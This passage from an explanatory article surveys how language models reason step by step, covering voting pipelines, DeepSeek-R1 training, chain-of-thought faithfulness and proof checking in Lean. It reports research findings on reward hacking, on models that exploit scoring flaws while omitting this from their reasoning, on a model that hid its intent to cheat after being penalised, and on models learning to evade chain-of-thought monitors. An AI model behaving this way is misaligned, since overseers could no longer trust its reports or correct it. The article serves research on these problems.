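| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes an error at any one step about a thousand times less likely, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this accuracy, a lead of three is enough for a 95% chance of finishing a million steps, and a lead of four for a billion.

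Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and a required lead of three. It made all the moves, with no errors in the final sequence. The program also threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's overlong answers were more likely to be wrong.

The formula assumes that the votes on a step fail independently, which was only roughly true. Before the program discarded suspicious answers, more steps had two wrong first votes than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to decide. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make the mistake more likely. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly finds that when errors in a majority vote have a shared cause, some risk of a wrong decision remains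 no matter how many voters there are. The inference module's mistake about Gary may be of this kind, since it made a similar one about Erin. Ten samples from the module might all give the same wrong answer, that Gary is smart.

The method also depends on someone knowing how to divide the problem. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined what a step was, and the strategy allows just one correct move in each position. They acknowledge that they tested execution of a plan, not the insight needed to form one. In a proof search, choosing the next step is the hard part. In Anne's puzzle, the votes could split between several valid steps, and the winner could be the useless conclusion that Anne is loud. They have also tried having language models propose and vote on ways to divide a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some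 important problems can't be divided into steps this small.

### Premises that nobody supplied

All of these designs need to be given the right information. Creswell and Shanahan assume that the system receives enough statements to answer the question, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely in most real-world settings. If nobody adds the June inspection to the premises about the bridge, even a perfect selection module will produce a proof that the bridge is safe. Searching for a proof that it is unsafe won't help, and the missing premise won't appear in the trace.

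Creswell and Shanahan hope future systems will retrieve their own premises. This would reduce dependence on a person's list but add another choice that a reader can't fully inspect, this time among thousands of sentences. The poor results on EntailmentBank's hardest task show how difficult that choice is. Retrieved sentences can also be false, so a reader checking an answer has to check them as well as the logic of the trace. If the bridge never passed its load test, the step from sentences 1 and 2 is still valid, but its conclusion may be wrong.

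### Can people find the mistakes?

A readable trace is useful only if readers notice its errors. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a modular system that answered questions about pictures of simple objects. It compared two versions of the system, one trained with expert-written programs as a guide and one without, against MAC, a system that also works in steps but has no specialized modules.

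People looked at a picture of what each system attended to at every step and rated how clearly they understood the process on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate test, the researchers hid the system's answer and asked people to predict whether it was right. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | Clarity rating | Correct predictions (%) | Accuracy of the system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
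| Modular, with expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Modular, without expert programs | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

People found both modular versions much clearer than MAC, but they could predict failures reliably better than chance only for the version without expert programs. The version they rated clearest had the lowest score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to display an intuitive program that didn't reflect how it solved the problem. If so, its explanation was plausible but not faithful.

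Two newer experiments used written solutions with planted errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check four- to seven-step solutions to school math problems. With ordinary text, participants detected 73.5% of the errors. With an interactive graph that connected each value to the values it came from, much like an entailment tree, they detected 85.6% and worked slightly faster. This is encouraging for pipelines that record such connections. But the interactive version also had color coding, a problem summary and buttons for moving through the steps, so the connections may not account for all of the improvement.

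But more structure doesn't always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, averaging about four steps. The table compares three of the formats.

| Format | Planted errors located (%) | False alarms on correct solutions (%) | Chosen as favorite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
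| A plan, then its execution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |

The format that most people preferred was among the worst for finding errors. When a problem was divided into subproblems, the format closest to modular pipelines, people found most of the errors but also saw many that weren't there. Each person judged only one problem in each format, so the percentages are rough. People located 95.5% of the errors in plain text in this study, but Zhou and colleagues reported only 73.5%. The two studies used different problems and different kinds of errors, which may affect a reader's success at least as much as the format does.

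Four to seven steps is short, and a longer trace can be hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about a chain of thought that contained errors. Several complained about its length, and four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to the premises. Some searched the web to check facts, which they would have had to do however well the trace was structured. A modular pipeline would have recorded the premises for them, but if it ran a long search, they could still have hundreds of steps to read.

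That record is useful because people are bad at working out such connections themselves. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning that two language models had written for simple math problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the missing one. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In one case, the model's statement that each sprint was 60 meters depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

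Levy and colleagues measured what influenced the model's next sentence, which isn't the same as what logically supports it. In Selection-Inference, a reader can see which premises the inference module received, but the same kind of hidden influence can affect the selection module. A sentence it didn't pick may have changed which ones it did, and a researcher would have to remove that sentence and rerun the selection to find out.

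## Do today's reasoning models answer the same complaints?

The pipelines of 2022 divided deduction among separate modules. Most progress since then has come from the opposite approach, in which a single model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that text, called a chain of thought, the model picks premises, draws conclusions, checks them and backtracks when a line of reasoning fails. These steps are not separated into modules, so all three complaints could still apply.

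### From a prompt to a training method

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put worked examples with intermediate steps into a prompt, and large models then wrote their own steps and solved more problems. Other researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples. These models had mostly learned to reason by imitating human-written text.

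*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a language model of 671 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. The researchers used a template that called for reasoning followed by an answer, and the model wrote 16 outputs for each question. A program rewarded each output for a correct final answer, or for computer code that passed its tests, and gave another reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The program did not score the reasoning itself.

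The training method compares outputs within a group. If *r*₁ to *r*_G are the rewards for *G* outputs to the same question, output *i* has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*₁ … *r*_G) / (standard deviation of *r*₁ … *r*_G).

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

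Each output gets a single advantage, which applies to all of its text. If one of the four correct outputs concluded that Anne is happy because she is kind and young people are loud, it would get the same advantage, 1.73, as a sound proof. Creswell and Shanahan trained their modules separately, which avoided rewarding unsound reasoning in this way.

The method still raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's outputs also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens without any instruction to write more. The model learned to do some of a search controller's work within its own text by reconsidering earlier steps and trying alternatives, often after writing "wait".

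After further training, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 61.8% of 366 competition problems, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens on average. Taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers raised its score on the AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%, and the DeepSeek researchers point out that separate samples can't build on one another.

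Model size also seems to matter. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later reached 22.3%. This fits Kazemi and colleagues' suggestion that small models need the work divided into smaller pieces. DeepSeek did not report results on RuleTaker or EntailmentBank, so its models can't be compared directly with the pipelines of 2022, but competition problems are much harder than three-step trees about school science.

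### Two attempts that DeepSeek gave up

The DeepSeek researchers had also tried two methods that resemble parts of those pipelines. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, much like Creswell and Shanahan's value function. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why it disappointed them. Defining a single step is hard in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. And a model in training will inevitably find ways to get high scores without reasoning well, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

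The pipelines of 2022 largely avoided the first two problems because the RuleTaker and EntailmentBank datasets came with proofs already divided into steps, whereas a competition problem usually comes with only an answer.

The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek borrowed from programs that play Go. The model divided its answers into parts, and a value model guided a search through possible continuations. The researchers then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. But text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so they capped how far the search could extend from each point, and the search could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge partial solutions well enough for the process to keep improving.

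They add that these failures don't prove that either approach is incapable of producing a good reasoning model. They found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, and they say tree search can help when a value model is already available. The failures came when they used these methods to train a model on a large scale.

### How models exploit rewards for single steps

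Research since then has mostly confirmed the warning about reward hacking, but it has also found ways to make step-level rewards useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula. For a problem *x* and steps *z*₁ to *z*_T, the reward for step *t* is

*r*ₜ = log *q*(*z*ₜ is correct | *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ),

where *q* is the process reward model's estimate. The textbook cites evidence that such feedback can be highly effective in mathematics, but warns that if the model rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, training may teach a language model to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

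As the formula shows, a process reward model reads the whole problem and every earlier step, whereas NLProofS's verifier received only a step's cited premises and its conclusion. A process reward model could therefore approve a step that draws "Anne is happy" from sentences 1 and 5, even if those two sentences don't prove it, because the other premises make it true.

The way step scores are combined can also favor shorter or longer answers. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so when these rewards are added up, an extra step can never raise the total. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each add up to −1.05, while one such step scores −0.11. Averaging can instead favor extra steps. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 0.75, but adding six trivially true steps raises it to 0.9.

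Models in training have exploited both weaknesses. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward came from the average step score and the rest from a verdict on the whole solution. The reward and the number of steps rose together during training. With another method, which had no penalty related to the number of steps, the model reduced its solutions to a single step.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports even cruder results. Trained against one kind of process reward model, the language model ended up producing empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. Trained against another, it stopped after one step. With a third, it put its full solution into one long step, which might be correct but would defeat the purpose of checking steps individually.

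*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that rewards based on checked final answers resist this kind of exploitation best, while step-level rewards locate errors better. The more basic problem may be that the judge is itself a trained network. In *ScalePRM*, models also quickly exploited a learned judge that gave only an overall verdict, and two versions reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 updates. But with the right constraints on format, a reward that took the reasoning into account produced a better model than training on known correct answers.

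Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tie step scores to answers that a program can check. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the challenge as adding feedback on steps without losing the reliability of the final check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several attempts. PRIME derives step rewards from whether final answers are correct, so nobody has to label the steps, and it keeps updating its reward model during training. RL Tango trains the model that writes solutions together with the one that judges their steps. Posterior GRPO, a method for computer code, rewards good reasoning only if the finished program works. A model therefore gets no reward for well-phrased reasoning when its program fails, but it can still be rewarded for a bad step in a working program if the judge misses it.

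### Who gets to read the reasoning?

A long chain of thought partly answers the transparency complaint. A developer can search it for the point where a solution went wrong, which is impossible when a model returns only "true".

But training for correct answers doesn't reward clear writing. The first version of DeepSeek's model produced chains of thought that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished version, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

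Users also depend on what the developer chooses to show. DeepSeek published its model's weights, which it can't take back, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and read every token. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Anthropic at first showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full, but introduced summaries with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, and Google began summarizing Gemini's reasoning the same month. Developers can change these policies with any release.

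A summary is a second model's account of what the first one wrote, which makes it a poor substitute for a trace. The second model may leave out the one invalid step or hide a gap between two others. A Selection-Inference trace gives the reader the exact sentences that the inference module received.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Even the full text may not show what the answer depended on. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". This pattern made the models more likely to answer "(A)" on new questions, and biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models' explanations supported the biased answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

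The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. On some tasks it changed often, while on others it mostly didn't depend on the reasoning. Larger models' answers tended to depend on the reasoning less, probably because those models could answer more of the questions without it.

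Neither study covered models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Hints included a user's suggestion that a professor favored a certain answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very likely used the hint, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it.

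Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether more reinforcement learning would make Claude's reasoning more faithful. Rewarding correct answers helped at first, but faithfulness leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

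These are failures to mention an influence, which is only one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. The hints were also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models systematically contradicted themselves by answering "yes" to both, and supported each answer with a reasonable-looking argument, for instance by choosing different figures for the same river.

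GPT-4o mini gave such contradictory pairs of answers in 13% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 7%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. So the two models that usually failed to mention hints rarely rationalized their answers in this way. Both findings can be true because a model can answer a pair of questions consistently and still leave out what influenced its answers. A percentage from one of these tests therefore doesn't measure how faithful a model is in general.

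Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning text could make the problem worse. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model can recognize and use a hint, such as a professor favoring "(C)", in a single pass through the network, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. But some problems take more operations in sequence than a single pass allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that part of the calculation then has to go through written text, and that a model that wrote something unrelated would fail.

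Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They gave models harmful tasks too difficult to do without written reasoning, and had another model check the text for signs of harm. The models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

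This is good evidence that written reasoning is informative on hard problems. But it doesn't answer Sanyal and colleagues' version of the dependence complaint, because a sentence the model needs may still depend on uncited premises. The argument also doesn't limit how much the model adds in a single pass between one written sentence and the next, and that amount may grow as models improve.

The closest test of the modular remedy on a chat model is still the 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Answering subquestions in separate contexts made the model somewhat less susceptible to misleading cues, but also somewhat less accurate. That result may not carry over to models like DeepSeek-R1, which often correct an early mistake later in the same text and could lose some of that ability if they did each part of the work in a separate context.

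### Proofs with nowhere to hide a bad step

The validity complaint is easier to test, because a program can check a proof in formal notation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a logic that uses letters in place of words. The problems contain no real-world content, such as planets or kind people, for a model to recall, and a short prompt can explain the notation.

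The easier set has 400 problems. Three quarters involve at most three letters, so there are at most eight combinations of true and false. The models had to name a rule of logic for every step. A strict checker rejected any deviation, while a lenient one allowed slips such as a missing semicolon or "*B* and *A*" in place of "*A* and *B*".

The harder set has 300 problems and no named rules. Every inference takes the form "*p* from *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ", with at most five premises. A program checks that each premise is available at that point in the proof, then uses a logic solver to check whether *p* follows. Apart from temporary assumptions, which the proofs also allow, this is almost exactly Creswell and Shanahan's definition of a valid trace. The limit of five premises was needed because some OpenAI models had produced one-line proofs that derived the goal from all the premises at once, which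 is valid but doesn't explain why the goal follows.

The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for seven of the models.

| Model | Easier problems, strict checker | Easier problems, lenient checker | Harder problems, lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 | 37 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 22 |
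| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21 | 60 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 1 |

The best models could therefore write valid proofs of simple statements almost every time without separate modules. The models were also improving quickly. Gemini 3.0 Pro had solved only 38% of the harder problems, about half as many as its successor, so models released later in 2026 may do much better.

Scores on the harder set depend heavily on the type of problem. Most of the top models did very well on long chains of implications, which are like Anne's puzzle with more steps. No model reached 40% on one type in which no small group of formulas conflicts and the contradiction appears only after counting across many of them.

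Some successes would be hard to reproduce in a pipeline that combines two or three sentences at a time. Seventy of the problems are disguised versions of a puzzle about coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In more than a dozen of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized from the formulas alone that they described such a network. It then found four points that were all linked to one another, so three colors weren't enough, and built its proof around them.

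The most demanding set uses a system with three basic patterns and one rule of inference. Even the statement "if *A*, then not not *A*" took Gemini 3.1 Pro nine steps and GPT-5.2 twenty-five. On 50 longer problems in this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved six, GPT-5.2 three and Gemini 3.0 Pro one. The other five models tested proved none. This set tests the ability to work at length in an awkward notation as much as it tests reasoning, and human logicians avoid writing proofs in such systems.

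### Errors that a model can recognize as errors

The invalid steps in the harder set were often elementary mistakes. In one case, GPT-5.2 established that *A*16 or *A*15 is true, then concluded from this alone that *A*15 is true. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded *A*4 from *A*10 and the premise that *A*4 implies *A*10. This is like concluding that Anne is kind because kind people are nice and Anne is nice.

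Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from every logically flawed proof by nine leading models. They then showed each step on its own to the model that wrote it and asked whether the conclusion followed. The models correctly rejected all 928 of their own invalid steps and gave a counterexample each time. The models also rated the questions as easy, with average difficulty between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5.

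The share of each model's 300 attempts that contained such an error ranged from 19% for GPT-5.2 (58 proofs) to 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance that a GPT-5.2 proof conflicts with the model's own judgment at nearly 40%, but they take that figure from an index that uses a logarithm to magnify small amounts of inconsistency, so it isn't a probability.

A low count doesn't always mean sound reasoning, either. The count for o3 was only 79, but many of its other attempts contained no proof. Some of these ended with a statement that o3 had given up, and others with the false claim that the goal didn't follow from the premises.

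Few lines contained errors, with conservative estimates ranging from 0.9% of lines for GPT-5.2 to 4.0% for GPT-5. If errors were independent, a 50-line proof would be free of them 63% of the time at GPT-5.2's rate and 13% at GPT-5's. The same compounding of errors limited the pipelines of 2022, which had much higher error rates.

The experiment gives the modular approach some of its best recent support. A model that wrote an invalid step with the whole problem in its context could reject the step when it received only the premises and the conclusion. NLProofS used a separate verifier to check steps in this way. Finding an error in a complete proof seems to be harder. In another task, the models checked 300 finished proofs, including 53 that had been deliberately corrupted. Gemini 3.1 Pro located the error in 88% of the corrupted proofs. GPT-5.2 located it in 64% and also rejected 12% of the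 sound proofs.

Adding a verifier might not fix the proofs. The models judged only wrong steps, so their perfect record doesn't show how often they would reject valid ones under the same conditions. After a bad step is rejected, the model also still has to find a good one, and Yang and colleagues found that NLProofS was limited mainly by the steps its prover suggested. Finally, the test grades only the proof a model submits, not the chain of thought before it, which could be better or worse.

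### Recognizing that nothing follows

A system that reasons validly must decline to answer when the premises don't settle the question. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. In their first task, the premises compare the prices of restaurant dishes, and the model has to work out one price through a chain of equations. The researchers removed one link from the chain in half of the problems, so the correct answer to those was "Unknown". In the second task, the model had to determine whether a conclusion followed from a chain of logical rules, and in about half the cases it didn't.

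They used three small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Without further training, the models' accuracy on answerable price problems fell to almost zero once the chain had more than six links. On the logic problems, the two larger models scored close to chance at eight steps, and the smallest did even worse because it often gave its answer in the wrong format.

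The researchers then trained the models on harder versions, with 5 to 14 links for prices and 15 steps for logic. The table shows the percentage of all questions answered correctly, including those that have no answer.

| Training | Prices, 0.6B | Prices, 1.7B | Prices, 3B | Logic, 0.6B | Logic, 1.7B | Logic, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 33.3 | 47.0 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, as for DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 61.0 | 78.3 | 50.3 |
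| The same, after training on easier problems | 50.0 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| The same, with a correct solution added (ANCHOR) | 60.6 | 99.3 | 65.7 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 78.3 |

The three scores of exactly 50% in the second row come from models that had learned to answer "Unknown" to every price problem. The advantage formula helps explain why. If every output in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore learned very little from the hard answerable problems, while answering "Unknown" earned a reward on every unanswerable one.

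Liu and colleagues designed ANCHOR to prevent this by putting a correct solution into every group, so that at least one output always has a positive advantage. ANCHOR clearly improved on plain reinforcement learning, but starting with easier problems did better than ANCHOR in four of the six comparisons. However, starting with easier problems failed completely for the smallest model on prices, and it depends on choosing problems of the right difficulty.

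The models were tiny by 2026 standards, so these scores are weak evidence about leading systems. The same incentive could affect larger models, though, because training that rewards only final answers teaches a model to abstain only if some training questions have no answer. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, tested 20 larger models on unanswerable and underspecified questions. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science.

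LAMBADA's program answers "Unknown" when it runs out of rules to try, but a reasoning model has to learn when to stop looking for an answer.

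## What changes when a formal checker judges each step?

A formal checker is ordinary software that compares each step of a proof with fixed rules. Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran one on proofs that the models had already finished, but developers can also build one into the system, so that a proof counts only if the checker accepts every step. NLProofS had a verifier too, but it was a trained network and could give a bad step a high score.

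The checker in most of the recent work is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Mathematicians call this kind of software a proof assistant. Anne's puzzle looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem anne_is_happy (Person : Type) (anne : Person)
    (Kind Nice Happy Young Loud : Person → Prop)
    (s1 : Kind anne)
    (s2 : ∀ x, Kind x → Nice x)
    (s3 : ∀ x, Nice x → Happy x)
    (s4 : Young anne)
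    (s5 : ∀ x, Young x → Loud x) :
    Happy anne :=
  s3 anne (s2 anne s1)
```

The lines from `s1` to `s5` are the five premises, `∀ x` means "for every x", and `Happy anne` is the goal. The last line is the proof. The part in parentheses applies sentence 2 to Anne, using sentence 1, to get "Anne is nice". Applying sentence 3 to this result gives "Anne is happy".

Suppose a model uses sentences 1 and 5 instead and writes `s5 anne s1`. Lean rejects this because sentence 5 requires a proof that Anne is young, and sentence 1 proves only that she is kind. Lean would also reject the inference module's mistaken step about Gary, because the rule about red and kind people would require a proof that Gary is red.

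Validity now depends on Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, rather than on anything a network has learned. This also changes the complaint about hidden dependence. A model that writes Lean may have all five premises in its input, and any of them may influence what it writes, but Lean accepts a step only if the premises named in that step are enough to prove it.

The language model's job also changes. In SCSearch, a language model drew each conclusion and a search procedure chose the premises. With a proof assistant, the model proposes the steps and a small program checks them. A logic solver searches for the proof itself, so the model only has to translate the problem into logic.

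### Translate first, then solve

Two systems from 2023 established the solver approach. In *Logic-LM*, Liangming Pan and colleagues had a language model rewrite a puzzle as formulas, which a program passed to a solver. If the solver returned an error message, the model used it to correct the formulas. In *LINC*, Theo Olausson and colleagues had the model translate each puzzle several times, ran the solver Prover9 on every version, and took the most common answer.

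Prover9 works by contradiction, so to prove that Anne is happy, it first assumes that she is not. Sentence 3 then implies that she is not nice, and sentence 2 that she is not kind, which contradicts sentence 1. If Prover9 can prove neither the goal nor its opposite, the system answers "Unknown".

With GPT-4, LINC scored 26 points higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter puzzles, but about the same on FOLIO, a set of problems written by people. This makes sense because ProofWriter's template sentences are easy to translate into formal logic. Olausson and colleagues describe a common failure in which the translation left out facts too obvious for the text to mention, which a solver can't fill in.

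A more recent system, *Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows that a sound solver doesn't guarantee a relevant result. One language model first reduces a text to a list of basic statements. A program called Δ1 then builds a contradiction from the list, and a second language model explains the contradiction in plain language and suggests how to repair it.

Δ1 doesn't search for contradictions in the text. It builds them from a fixed pattern. Given the list "Anne is kind", "Anne is nice" and "Anne is happy", it would produce four clauses:

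1. Anne is kind.
2. If Anne is kind, she is nice.
3. If Anne is kind and nice, she is happy.
4. Anne is not all three.

The four clauses can't all be true, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. Δ1 therefore guarantees that, for each clause, the other three disprove it. However, the fourth clause appears nowhere in Anne's puzzle and is there only because the pattern always ends that way.

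The same thing happens in the paper's medical example. The input has three rules: infections tend to raise the white blood cell count, a high count often comes with fever, and a patient with both fever and an infection typically needs antibiotics. These rules don't conflict, because a patient could have all four features. Δ1 adds two clauses: the patient has an infection, and the four features can't all occur together. The sample explanation then reports a tension between the antibiotics rule and the others, and recommends stricter criteria for prescribing.

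Xu and colleagues intend the output to guide an expert revising the rules, and it may prompt useful questions. But the guarantee covers only the clauses that Δ1 built, and they present case studies without measuring how often the explanations match the original text.

### A planner that never writes the proof

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) divides the work differently. It proves identities that need induction, polynomial inequalities, and facts about divisibility. A language model with only 135 million parameters chooses an operation from a list of 194 and fills in the details. A conventional program carries out the operation in exact arithmetic and returns the result, and the model chooses again. At the end, another program uses templates to convert the chosen operations into Lean code, which Lean checks.

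One problem was to show that a certain polynomial in six variables is never less than −7. The system added 7 to the polynomial, then subtracted five squared terms, such as 2(*w* − 1)² and 2(*u* − 3)², one at a time, leaving 28. Squares are never negative and 28 is positive, so the inequality holds.

The design is meant to address the way small error rates add up in long proofs. In a small test, the model wrote 79% of the numbers correctly, but the average proof had 14.9 numbers, and all of them had to be right. If the errors are independent, about 3% of such proofs should succeed, and Lean accepted one of 20.

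Zhou and Li tested several versions of the system on 218 longer problems:

| How the system produced the proof | Proofs accepted by Lean |
|---|---|
| The model wrote all the text | 0 |
| The model wrote the text, and the arithmetic program supplied the numbers | 1 |
| The model only planned, and templates supplied the text | 117 |
| The same, with up-to-date results available for each choice | 191 |

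Even in the first version, the model chose a fully correct sequence of operations for 117 problems, but none of the proofs it wrote were valid, so its planning was much better than its proof writing.

The third version always failed at the last step, where the model must classify the remaining number, because the model's input there was one step out of date. Correcting the input solved another 74 problems, while giving the last step more weight in training made the results slightly worse. A developer could find this fault because the system records every choice and every result separately. The pipelines of 2022 were meant to allow this kind of inspection.

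DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs directly, solved 18 of the same problems. The comparison is unfair, as Zhou and Li acknowledge, because that model had no arithmetic program or templates. The problems also came from the same generators as SCOPE's training data.

Results on Lean-Workbook, a public collection, show how narrow the system is. Of 132,378 usable problems, 48,106 fit SCOPE's list of operations after the researchers extended it, and they could produce and grade proofs for only 3,536. Lean accepted 2,132 of these, or 60%, but other programs wrote many of the plans. In a test where the model did all the planning, it succeeded on 281 of 623 problems. SCOPE also receives its problems as structured data, so it doesn't have to translate ordinary language.

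### Thirteen million lines

General-purpose models have since written formal proofs on a far larger scale, without SCOPE's fixed list of operations. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days in August 2026. The Lean version has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A Lean proof must include every step, even the obvious ones that human readers can fill in.

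At this length, even one uncorrected error per million lines would almost certainly invalidate the proof. With a checker, an agent can fail any number of times without affecting the proof, because failed attempts never become part of it.

The project also relied on a kind of search controller. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorems with the final goal at the top. Each theorem depends on simpler ones below it, and the agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. This resembles LAMBADA's backward chaining, although the agents could also invent the intermediate statements.

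Prove2Me checks each theorem using only the statements directly below it. The 2022 pipelines restricted what a model received when it drew a conclusion, whereas Prove2Me restricts what the checker uses and lets the agents read anything.

Lean can reject a bad proof, but it doesn't flag false statements before someone tries to prove them. The agents had to check for these themselves, usually by reviewing one another's statements before starting work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document with excerpts from Claude's reasoning, describes a false statement that passed one such review on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about. Mistakes like this waste time, but they can't make the finished proof invalid.

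In October, Axiom Math completed an even larger project, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

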